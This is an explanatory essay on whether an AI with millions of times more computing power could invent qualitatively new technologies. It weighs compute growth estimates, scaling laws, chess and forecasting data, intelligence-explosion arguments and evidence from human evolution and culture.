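# Whether a mind with vastly more computing power could invent qualitatively new technologies, and how to reason about it

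## The question and the terms it needs

Invention has always depended on human thought and the tools and materials available at the time. Computers now do part of that thinking, and the amount of computation they use grows by a large factor every year. Suppose a machine had thousands or millions of times the computing power of today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or of a human brain. Could it invent kinds of technology that people would never have reached, or would have reached only centuries later? Or would extra thinking help less and less, until experiments, materials and the laws of physics limited what anyone could build?

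Both halves of the question are ambiguous. "A million times more computing power" could mean a million researchers working side by side, one researcher thinking a million times faster, a single mind of a kind that has never existed, or a very detailed simulation of molecules with no mind involved. "New technology" covers both the smartphone, most of whose parts were already on sale, and the nuclear reactor, which relied on physics that was once unknown. Two people who agree about every fact can give opposite answers because they are picturing different machines or different inventions.

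The modern form of the question goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since that includes designing machines, it could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who later argued that nobody can predict what follows such an event, quotes the sentence with this proviso. In the extracts on organism.earth, Good also says the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, which it did not.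 The argument also leaves out testing. A mind can design an invention by thinking, but finding out whether it works may take a laboratory or ten years of waiting. Good's conclusion follows if invention is limited mainly by thought, and much of the later disagreement is about whether it is.

Good compared his machine with a single clever person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, an ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The report restricts the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited time and tools could match any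 ASI by building one first. Programs that excel in one domain, such as the Go player AlphaGo, do not qualify. The definition doesn't include a hardware requirement, and a machine with a million times today's computing power might fail to meet it if nobody knew how to use that power.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute here means the number of elementary operations a computer can perform, in total or per second. The word is often used more loosely, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for hardware, software and infrastructure together. The numbers are so large that people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. AI developers use training compute to make a model, by adjusting its internal numbers to fit data, and inference compute to run the finished model.

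The factor of a million cannot plausibly come from building more of today's data centers. The largest AI data center listed in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the largest sites draw close to a gigawatt of power. A million such sites would draw roughly fifty times the power that humanity now uses for all purposes. Most of the increase would therefore have to come from better chips and from getting more out of each operation.

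Effective compute takes the last of these into account by multiplying physical compute by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, effective compute triples on the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round to ten. At that rate, effective compute would grow a millionfold in six years.

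They do not present this as a firm forecast. They say that growth rates may change and that outsiders can estimate the leading laboratories' algorithmic gains only indirectly. The hardware factor is the most secure of the three, since Epoch AI finds that AI chips have delivered 1.49 times more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Hardware and investment together give a factor of 3.75, and how closely this matches measured growth depends on which compute is counted. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The world's total stock of AI chips has grown more slowly, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 by Epoch AI's count, and the computing power of newly sold chips is now growing only 2.5-fold a year. If sales continue at that pace, the total's growth rate must also fall towards 2.5-fold a year. The top laboratories have grown faster than the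 world total by taking a larger share of it, which they cannot do forever. Epoch AI thinks that their growth could become tied to total chip production within a few years, when spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

The algorithmic factor is by far the least certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates to get about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. If those extremes replace DeepMind's factor of 3, effective compute grows between 6-fold and 28-fold a year, and a millionfold increase takes about eight years or about four. The fivefold disagreement about the algorithmic factor therefore changes the time only about twofold. The bigger uncertainty is whether growth will continue that long.

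It is also questionable whether algorithmic progress is a multiplier at all. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing innovations from small models one at a time. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten combined. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from changes that help more at larger scales. The main one is the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text step by step, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017 gives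 a factor of about 77.

So the gain depends on how much compute one already has and on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues note that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. "A million times more effective compute" means "as good as some particular older method would be with a million times more operations". The number doesn't measure how good that would be.

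### Four ways to spend it

The simplest way to use extra compute is to run more copies of the same mind. Software can be copied perfectly, memories included, and Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies could directly share what they learn. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold.

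In the standard economic model of research, copies of a mind add up to a better inventor, because the model counts research effort in interchangeable units. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many different tasks. Copies help only with the tasks the mind can do, and the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Even on the tasks the mind can do, copies waste some effort, since people or programs working in parallel repeat one another's work.

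The same mind can also run faster. Anthropic sells a small version of this in *Fast mode*, which delivers output up to 2.5 times faster from the same model, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". We might expect making a mind faster to help at least as much as adding more minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argues that a fast enough single mind can do whatever a group can, while a group can't split up a problem in which each step depends on the one before. The guide mentions that groups have the advantage of varied knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

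Experiments with current AI agents do not settle the question. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), doubling an agent's working time from six hours to twelve raised its average score on one task from 52.0 to 52.7. Using the same total time for two cooperating agents, working six hours each, raised it by 5.4 points. However, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that on all five of its benchmarks, newer models gained less from parallel attempts than older ones, and often gained more from a single long attempt. The two results are compatible because the agents in the first paper worked together, while the parallel attempts in the second were independent. Still, the small gain from longer thinking seems to be partly a weakness of particular models rather than a fixed fact about thought.

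Compute can instead go into a larger or better-trained mind. Bostrom uses the term "quality superintelligence" for a mind that can do intellectual work humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things other animals cannot. This use of compute bears most directly on whether a machine could invent something that humans could not. It is also the hardest to reason about, because "ten times faster" and "ten times as many" have clear meanings, but nobody has a good account of what a mind ten times better would be.

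Finally, compute can be used to simulate the physical world. A computer can solve the equations for the air around a wing, or for the electrons in a molecule, to predict how the wing or molecule would behave. Simulation replaces experiment more than it replaces thought, because some mind still has to choose what to simulate. The equations also have to be known and solvable with the compute available. Genewein and colleagues suspect that simulations of the weather, living organisms and whole economies cannot be precise enough. Where that is true, the experiment has to run in the real world and takes as long as the physical process does. All four uses share the same supply of compute, so operations used to simulate a molecule can't also be used to work out which molecule to simulate.

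### What counts as a new technology

It helps to sort inventions by how much of the necessary physics people already knew. The three grades below are this report's own and don't follow an established taxonomy.

Recombination means building a new technology from effects that people already understand and control. For example, companies were selling processors, radios, lithium-ion batteries, touch-sensitive screens and satellite positioning receivers well before Apple released the iPhone in 2007. Combining them in a pocket-sized smartphone took a great deal of skill, but it didn't require discovering anything new about nature.

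Other technologies rest on a new effect under known laws, meaning behaviour that established physics allows but nobody had predicted or could compute. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs that a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen loses its electrical resistance at around 30 kelvin. The previous record, about 23 kelvin, had stood since 1973. Within a year, related materials worked above 77 kelvin, where cheap liquid nitrogen can cool them. Physicists had known the laws that govern electrons and atomic nuclei since the 1920s, so in a sense the equations had implied the result for sixty years. But no one had derived it, and physicists still had no agreed explanation decades after the discovery.

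The last grade needs new fundamental physics, meaning laws, forces or particles that nobody yet knows. Nuclear energy was in this grade in 1890. Henri Becquerel came across radioactivity in 1896, Ernest Rutherford inferred the atomic nucleus in 1911, and James Chadwick found the neutron in 1932. No amount of calculation with the equations of 1890 would have produced a reactor design. But a very good reasoner might have suspected that something was missing from those equations. Lord Kelvin had calculated that slow contraction could have kept the Sun shining for only some tens of millions of years, and geologists thought the Earth was far older than that.

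The grades depend on the date. By 1939, after the discovery of fission, the reactor was an engineering problem. The grades also depend on compute, because a faster computer may routinely calculate an effect that nobody can calculate today, which makes that effect available for recombination. They do not measure importance. The smartphone has changed daily life far more than high-temperature superconductors have.

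### Diminishing returns and saturation

"Returns to intelligence" means how much more gets discovered when more or better thinking is applied and everything else stays fixed. These returns diminish when each further unit of input adds less than the one before. They saturate when the total approaches a ceiling that no further input can lift. People who doubt the power of extra compute often say that the returns diminish, which is probably true, but returns can diminish without saturating.

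Suppose two imaginary fields of research each yield 10 discoveries with today's compute. Let *C* be compute as a multiple of today's. In one field the number of discoveries grows logarithmically, as 10 + 10 log₁₀ *C*. In the other it is 20*C*/(*C* + 1), which can never exceed 20.

| Compute (*C*) | Logarithmic field | Bounded field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 30 | 19.8 |
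| 1,000 | 40 | 19.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 | 19.99998 |

Returns diminish in both fields. In the logarithmic field, the first 10 extra discoveries take 9 units of compute, and the last 10 in the table take 900,000. Yet the total has no ceiling, and if compute grows tenfold a year, the field produces 10 more discoveries every year. In the bounded field, almost all the discoveries have been made after the first hundredfold increase. An observer who had seen only the first two rows would have trouble telling the fields apart, because 20 and 18.2 are close and real data are noisy.

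A ceiling on performance may also come from the task rather than the mind. In the experiments with agent teams, repeated single attempts at problems that were easy for the model soon reached the top score, so a team could add little. Similarly, an ASI cannot play noughts and crosses better than a child who plays it perfectly. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted, and they expect diminishing returns or hard limits on effective compute to determine how far it gets. They also list limits that would apply to any intelligence, such as the speed of light and the time that physical experiments take, but they admit that it is still hard to tell from these whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

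## How much capability each tenfold increase in compute buys

Researchers have measured what a tenfold increase in compute does to several kinds of system. For language models they summarise the results as scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs of different sizes. A language model learns by predicting the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its loss is high when it gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since nobody can always guess how a sentence will go on. The avoidable part, *L*, falls as a power of the training compute *C*:

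*L* = *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ

Here *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs. Using results from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times as much training compute. That makes α about 0.154, so each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, and a millionfold increase removes 88%. Equal percentage reductions in avoidable loss therefore take equal multiples of compute, whatever the starting point.

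Loss is hard to interpret, so Fogelson and colleagues use a simple formula to convert it into the share of questions a model gets right. If an answer has *T* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability e⁻ᴸ, it gets the whole answer right with probability e⁻ᴸᵀ. With a millionfold more compute, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly would then reach just under 99%, and one that answers only 1% correctly would reach about 58%. The same reduction in loss therefore raises the score slightly on an easy test and greatly on a hard one. The formula assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent and final, which is not quite true of models that can notice an error and go back.

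### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) is the widest comparison outside language models, though it predates the current generation of AI. It collects records of computing power and performance in five fields, some going back to the 1950s. In each field, every tenfold increase in compute raised performance by roughly the same amount. The paper measures chess and Go performance in Elo ratings, which predict the results of games. A player rated 100 above an opponent should take 64% of the points from their games. The last column below extends the trends by six orders of magnitude of compute.

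| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained by compute | Gain from a millionfold increase, if the line continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 1,452 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 1,476 Elo points |
| Temperature forecast, three days ahead | error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% | error falls by 2 °F |
| Protein structure (score out of 100) | 6.7 points | 87% | 40 points |
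| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | 43 percentage points | 85% | 258 percentage points |

The last two lines can't continue that far. The best protein program in the data already scored 92 out of 100, and no company can raise its success rate by 258 percentage points. The forecast error was about 3 °F in 2017, so it could arithmetically fall to 1 °F, though the physics of the atmosphere may prevent that.

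Some of the slopes are also uncertain. The protein line is based on five programs, and BP was the only one of four oil companies whose data Thompson and colleagues considered usable. More importantly, newer programs had better algorithms as well as faster computers, so some of the improvement in a plot against compute came from the algorithms.

Chess allows a cleaner test because testers can give the same program more time. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, publish such matches in *Useful data*. In an older match, eight times the thinking time added 218 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Thompson and colleagues' figure of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute is about the same rate.

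But the gain shrinks as programs get stronger. In 2016 tests of another program, Komodo, the first doubling of time added 144 points and the eighth only 51, according to *Doubling of time control*, an analysis by members of a chess programming forum. In Stockfish's newer matches, between version 14 (2021) and version 17 (2024), eight times the thinking time narrowed the older version's deficit by 64 points when games began from balanced positions and by 118 when they began from positions that favoured one side. Those gains are about 21 and 39 points per doubling. They differ mostly because of draws. Stockfish's developers explain that strong programs now draw nearly every game against each other from balanced positions, so a better program has few chances to win.

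### Felten's case against an explosion

In January 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to question Good's intelligence explosion in a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The ratings of chess programs had risen almost linearly for more than thirty years, while hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially. Designing better machines might follow a similar pattern. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, then its intelligence after time *T* grows like *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this plausible, though he didn't claim to know it was true, and thought its plausibility was enough to cast doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

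I think the weak point in Felten's argument is its assumption about what a designer's ability determines. Suppose a designer's ability is the logarithm of its compute. If ability determines how many operations per second the designer adds each year, compute grows almost linearly, as in Felten's equation. But if ability determines the percentage by which the designer speeds up its machines each year, ability grows exponentially and compute grows even faster. Hardware has improved by percentages, though with a growing research effort behind it. So logarithmic returns don't by themselves rule out an intelligence explosion.

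Readers also objected that Felten's straight line depended on the choice of scale. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he agreed that exponentiating every Elo rating would give a scale that predicts games equally well and makes progress look exponential. He preferred Elo because chess players had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI. He also thought the dispute would soon be moot, since perfect play would rate around 3600 and the best programs were already near 3400 or 3500.

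That forecast has held up fairly well, if a little late. In the longest games that the Computer Chess Index (2026) rates, Stockfish rose from 3397 in February 2018 to 3606 in October 2021, slightly faster than the historical 50 points a year. It then took more than four years to reach 3665, at about 14 points a year. Stockfish has passed 3600, but ratings from different lists aren't strictly comparable. Perfect play may not even have a fixed rating. Kai Laskos, a participant in the Komodo discussion, later noted that a perfect program might rate below some imperfect ones because it would not set traps for weaker opponents.

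### The same skill on two scales

The problem of scale also arises outside chess. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One gives the AI tasks of a fixed length and cares how often the result is correct, which can never exceed 100%. The other cares about the longest task the AI can complete with tolerable reliability, which has no obvious maximum. As compute grows, the first engineer eventually stops noticing when models improve, while the second continues to notice.

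On the second engineer's scale, returns have not been logarithmic. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that time horizon and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Their model of AI research implies that the two growth rates must be proportional, so each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the horizon by a constant factor, whereas a logarithmic law would add a constant amount. Slower growth in compute would therefore slow the growth of the horizon. Under OpenAI's projection of its own compute, Whitfill and colleagues expect models to manage month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation implies. They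 acknowledge that their experimental evidence is limited, and their model assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as compute investment allows.

The claim that intelligence grows as the logarithm of compute therefore means little until one specifies the units of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues expect that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between.

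### An estimate in IQ points

An argument from 2026 estimates the gain from each tenfold increase in effective compute in IQ points, the one unit of intelligence that most people have some feeling for. AI models tend to go from under 10% to over 90% on a typical test in about a year, during which effective compute grows roughly tenfold. IQ tests have a similar curve. A person's chance of answering a particular question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, although the range is 25 for some questions and more than 70 for others. Matching the widths of the two curves makes a tenfold increase in effective compute worth about 50 IQ points, with a range of 25 to 100.

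Six tenfold increases in compute would then add 300 points, with a range of 150 to 600. A machine that started at the human average of 100 would end up at about 400.

A more direct check gives a lower figure. The TrackingAI project gives models an IQ test whose questions are not online, and the best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026. At 15 to 20 points a year, six orders of magnitude would add only 90 to 120 points. Defenders of the higher figure reply that AI abilities are uneven. Some test questions are much easier for a model than for a person and others much harder, so a model's total score rises more slowly than its success on any single question. That may be right, but it makes the 50 points a guess about how much a more human-like AI would gain.

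A more basic objection is that the S-shaped curves result from how the tests are designed. Designers rarely publish a test that current models already pass, and they mix easy and hard questions so that the test stays useful for a while. Scores on any fixed test also have less room to improve as they approach 100%. We would therefore probably see S-shaped curves however fast AI was improving. The usual reply is that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width only when plotted against the logarithm of compute. This is some evidence that the logarithm is a convenient scale, but the widths still partly depend on which questions the designers chose.

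An IQ of 400 probably doesn't mean anything. IQ scores rank people within a population, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 400 is 20 standard deviations above the mean, and in a normal distribution fewer than one person in 10⁸⁸ would score that high. Good data exist only up to about 145. Researchers could try to define higher scores by the difficulty of the questions instead, but someone would have to write those questions and know how hard they were. Until then, the figure of 400 only restates the assumption that each tenfold increase in compute adds 50 points.

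### Why logarithmic gains can still matter

The success rate on a particular task has a clear meaning, so it is a better place to see what logarithmic gains amount to. Let *x* be the base-ten logarithm of effective compute, and suppose that the probability of success *p* follows a logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀)))

The machine succeeds half the time at *x*₀, and *k* sets the steepness. Rearranging gives

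ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k*(*x* − *x*₀)

The left side is −ln 9 at a success rate of 10% and +ln 9 at 90%. If going from 10% to 90% takes one order of magnitude of compute, then *k* = 2 ln 9 ≈ 4.39. The left side rises by 2 ln 99 ≈ 9.19 between 1% and 99%, and 9.19 / 4.39 ≈ 2.09. So going from 1% to 99% takes about 2.1 orders of magnitude, or about 120 times more compute.

The upper end of the curve matters more than it seems. On these assumptions, going from a 90% to a 99% chance of success takes about 3.5 times more compute. If a project has twenty steps that must all go right, that improvement on each step raises the project's chance of success from 12% to 82%. The lower end can matter too, since a 1% chance may be enough when a machine can try many times and somebody can check the answers.

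However, the result depends heavily on the curve. In the simple scaling-law model from the beginning of this section, going from 10% to 90% takes nearly nine orders of magnitude of training compute rather than one. A millionfold increase raises the chance of success on a task from 1% to 58% in that model, but to near certainty on the logistic curve. Real test scores have risen much faster than the scaling-law model predicts, probably because effective compute includes better algorithms, and because developers now train models on problems like those in the tests and let them think for longer. Some algorithms, like the transformer, also help more at larger scales, which complicates the estimate further.

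### Twelve orders of magnitude

Felten's intuition was that huge increases in compute buy modest improvements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who works on AI forecasting, had nearly the opposite one. His *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) imagines that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, while the ideas available remained those of 2020. A training run could then use 10³⁵ operations where the largest had used about 10²³. Kokotajlo describes five things that people might build:

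- a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on thousands of video games and the text of the internet
- a vastly larger successor to the language model GPT-3, organised into bureaucracies of copies that divide up tasks
- a simulated world in which intelligence evolves
- an engineering program that simulates and improves designs over a thousand generations
- a search through simulated brains

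He gave this a 90% chance of producing transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's estimates at the time implied roughly 50%.

Nobody has run anything close to this experiment. At the growth rates given earlier, training compute rose by about four orders of magnitude from 2020 to 2026, and better algorithms would add almost three more in effective compute. That makes about seven of the twelve, but the thought experiment rules out new algorithms, so only the first four count. Still, the second project now looks much less fanciful. Teams of language-model agents divide up long tasks, and Genewein and colleagues cite a 500,000-line program that AI ported to another programming language in under two weeks. This supports Kokotajlo's view that language models had much room to improve, but it doesn't test the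 simulated evolution or the simulated brains.

Of the five programs, the engineering one is the closest to invention, and he was least sure about it. He cited an evolutionary search that designed better antennas for a NASA spacecraft than the contractor did, but he doubted whether much more of the same would be a big deal. He was confident about building a mind, which doesn't settle what that mind could then invent. Twelve tenfold increases in compute might well be enough to build one, even if capability grows only logarithmically.

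### Search needs good guesses

Some of Kokotajlo's projects rely on searching an enormous number of possibilities. Genewein and colleagues warn that, beyond toy problems, simply giving a brute-force search more compute fails in virtually every domain, including chess. The breakthroughs came from better priors, meaning built-in or learned expectations about where good solutions lie, and from shortcuts for judging a position without playing it out.

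Chess shows how large the difference is. A player usually has about 30 legal moves. A program that examines all of them must do about 30 times as much work for each extra half-move it looks ahead, so a millionfold increase in compute lets it search only about four half-moves deeper. Stockfish discards more than 90% of moves, and at great depth its work grows by a factor of only about 1.5 per half-move, so the same increase lets it search about 34 half-moves deeper. Its search is less thorough because it sometimes discards a good move, but the extra depth makes it play far better.

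Compute can also help produce the priors. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned which moves were worth considering by playing against itself, and a trained network can store what a long search has found so nobody has to repeat the search. But AlphaZero could learn this way because the rules of chess determine who has won at the end of every game.

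## Whether human minds are close to a ceiling

Researchers measure scaling on tasks that people can already do, such as playing chess or answering test questions, so their measurements can't show whether a better mind could do things that people can't do at all. The closest thing to evidence on that question is the step from apes to humans.

A human brain is only three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. Yet chimpanzees fish for termites with stripped twigs and crack nuts with stones, while humans, whose ancestors separated from theirs some six or seven million years ago, have landed on the Moon. Some argue from this that a modest difference between minds can produce qualitatively different technology, which the lesser mind could neither have invented nor understood. A millionfold increase in compute is about ten successive fourfold increases, so if brain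 volume and compute were comparable, machines might have ten steps ahead of them like the one from chimpanzee to human.

The step from ape to human isn't comparable to giving a mind more computing power. Yudkowsky (2013) explains why in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report that is otherwise sympathetic to the analogy. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement were enough to turn an ape's brain into a human one, evolution would have got there much sooner. Yudkowsky concludes that most of the difference lies in better algorithms. Nobody knows how much of the gap extra hardware alone would have closed.

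Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominid brains that extra thinking kept bringing benefits. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking brought little benefit, the species would put the spare energy to other uses and its brains would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. This is good evidence that returns had not collapsed on the way to humans, but those returns were surviving children, and bigger brains may have helped by outwitting rivals rather than by making better tools. The evidence also stops at the human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong selection for size in recent evolutionary history.

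### More minds or better ones

If most of the gap is software, how a machine uses its compute matters a great deal. Yudkowsky's informal ranking puts quantity of minds lowest, size and speed above it, and quality, meaning better algorithms, at the top. Speed ranks above quantity because some problems can't be split up, and quality ranks highest because no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output.

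Yudkowsky's main example of human minds combining poorly is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people. The team chose its moves by majority vote, with advice from several strong young players. It played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won in 62 moves. However, Kasparov was reading the team's public discussions during the game, which Yudkowsky admits weakens the evidence substantially.

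The economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy that grows by copying human-level minds. He replied to Yudkowsky that leaving better minds out of a model did not mean he thought their effects were negligible. The ranking is plausible, but it doesn't show how much better the top option is, or whether anyone will find the algorithms it requires.

### Culture as the rival explanation

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, thinks intelligence is the wrong explanation for why humans have been more successful than apes. In slides for a lecture at the London School of Economics, Henrich (2016) writes that the secret of human success is "not our intelligence". Humans get much smarter between the ages of two and a half and 25, and apes do not. In 2007, the psychologists Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children.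 The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were far better at learning from others.

On this view, an adult human seems clever mostly because earlier generations have solved so many problems. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that the human brain's extra 56 billion neurons evolved mainly for learning from other people and passing on the results. They also point out that several people often invent the same thing independently, as happened with calculus and the telephone. Such coincidences should be rare if an invention needed one exceptional brain. They make more sense if the ingredients were already circulating and many people could combine them.

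The best examples are technologies whose users don't know why they work. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Joseph Henrich*), Henrich describes bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste but leaves enough poison to do harm over the years. South American peoples developed a long procedure that removes the danger. When the plant reached Africa without the procedure, people processed it badly and fell ill. The Hadza, who hunt with bows in Tanzania, told researchers that they had never tried making a bow from other materials and couldn't explain why the wood's compression matters. European explorers with far more modern equipment starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years.

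Henrich's theory also predicts that larger and better-connected populations will have better technology, whatever their members' individual abilities. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes his evidence from Polynesia and Oceania, where more populous islands had richer traditional toolkits. In American patent records from 1880 to 1940, more populous counties produced more inventions per person, and people with the same surname patented more when they lived in more diverse counties.

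All this explains well why one human raised alone would not build a spacecraft, but not why chimpanzees can't take part. Yudkowsky imagines transferring skills directly between chimpanzees' brains, and expects that chimpanzees still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. His example of a concept they cannot represent is the number thirty-seven. According to Henrich's slides, the Oksapmin of New Guinea have a counting system that stops at 27. So the number thirty-seven is partly a cultural invention, but an Oksapmin child can learn it at school, unlike a chimpanzee.

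The two explanations are also more compatible than their advocates suggest. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the expected number of generations until the first failure is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small improvement in individual brains could therefore greatly increase what a population retains. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) uses the 90% and 95% figures to suggest that culture may become useful rather abruptly. A reader objected, in what Ngo accepted was a good point, that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a population can keep might still rise smoothly.

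If humans pulled ahead of other animals mainly by accumulating culture, it is less clear that machines can make a similar jump. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* notes that in other animals, nearly everything a generation learns is lost when it dies. Humans gained enormously by passing knowledge on, but language models already learn from the written record, so they start with that advantage. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only 1% of the way to full knowledge sharing, because they rely on slow speech and years of schooling, while AI systems could copy complete skills. But he concedes that going from no sharing to 1% might matter more than going from 1% to 99%.

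Perfect sharing is not always an advantage, either. Henrich and Muthukrishna find that a population can be too well connected, because everyone adopts the first decent solution and stops developing the others. For example, more than a third of cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but they largely vanished for a century after Ford's Model T appeared in 1908. A million copies of one AI would have a similar problem, since they would start with the same knowledge and habits of thought.

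### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different reply in 2018. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, and a talent for technology or for passing on knowledge would have done little for the individual that had it. There may therefore have been simple changes to the chimpanzee brain that would have greatly improved these talents but that evolution did not select for. Once circumstances changed and the talents became useful, the changes came quickly. On this view, the apparent leap in intelligence came from a change in what evolution selected for. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so they should find such improvements one by one, and progress should be smoother.

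Ngo doubts both parts of this. He very roughly estimates a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. For instance, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised early neural networks in 1969, the field largely dismissed an approach that now dominates it.

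Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defends Christiano in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He imagines a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it fast. Anyone who measured only the physicist's skill at algebra would see a sudden jump, but the physicist had not been trying to learn it before. Shah thinks evolution similarly had not been selecting for culture, whereas developers are trying to build intelligent systems, even if clumsily.

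Christiano's reply seems strong against the expectation of a sudden leap, but it has much less force against the claim that better minds can develop technology different in kind. If simple changes to an ape's brain were enough to make spacecraft possible, then small differences between minds can matter enormously, and gradual progress may lead just as far as a sudden leap.

### Universal explainers and closed minds

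Some people accept that humans stand far above apes but deny that anything could stand as far above humans. The best-known argument for this view comes from the physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks something similar is true of creating explanations, which is a kind of computation. He argues that this ability comes all at once, much as a modest change turns a calculator that can do only certain calculations into a machine that can compute anything computable. In his view, people are "universal explainers" because they have this ability, which apes lack. Another mind could be faster or have more memory, but people can add both with tools, and it could not understand anything that people cannot. Deutsch argues that to say otherwise is to treat part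 of the world as inexplicable, which is no better than believing in the supernatural.

The philosopher Colin McGinn defended nearly the opposite view in 1989. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and human minds are biological organs too, so McGinn expects them to have limits of their own. He proposes that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. That property would be natural, and a differently built mind might understand it easily. If he is right, Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural fails, because something can have an explanation that humans are unable to understand.

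Daniel Dennett pointed out a weakness in McGinn's examples. Humans can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness, while a monkey cannot even ask about electrons. An example of something beyond human understanding is hard to produce, because a human would have to describe it. For the same reason, the fact that every future technology people can imagine seems within human grasp is little evidence that no technology lies beyond it.

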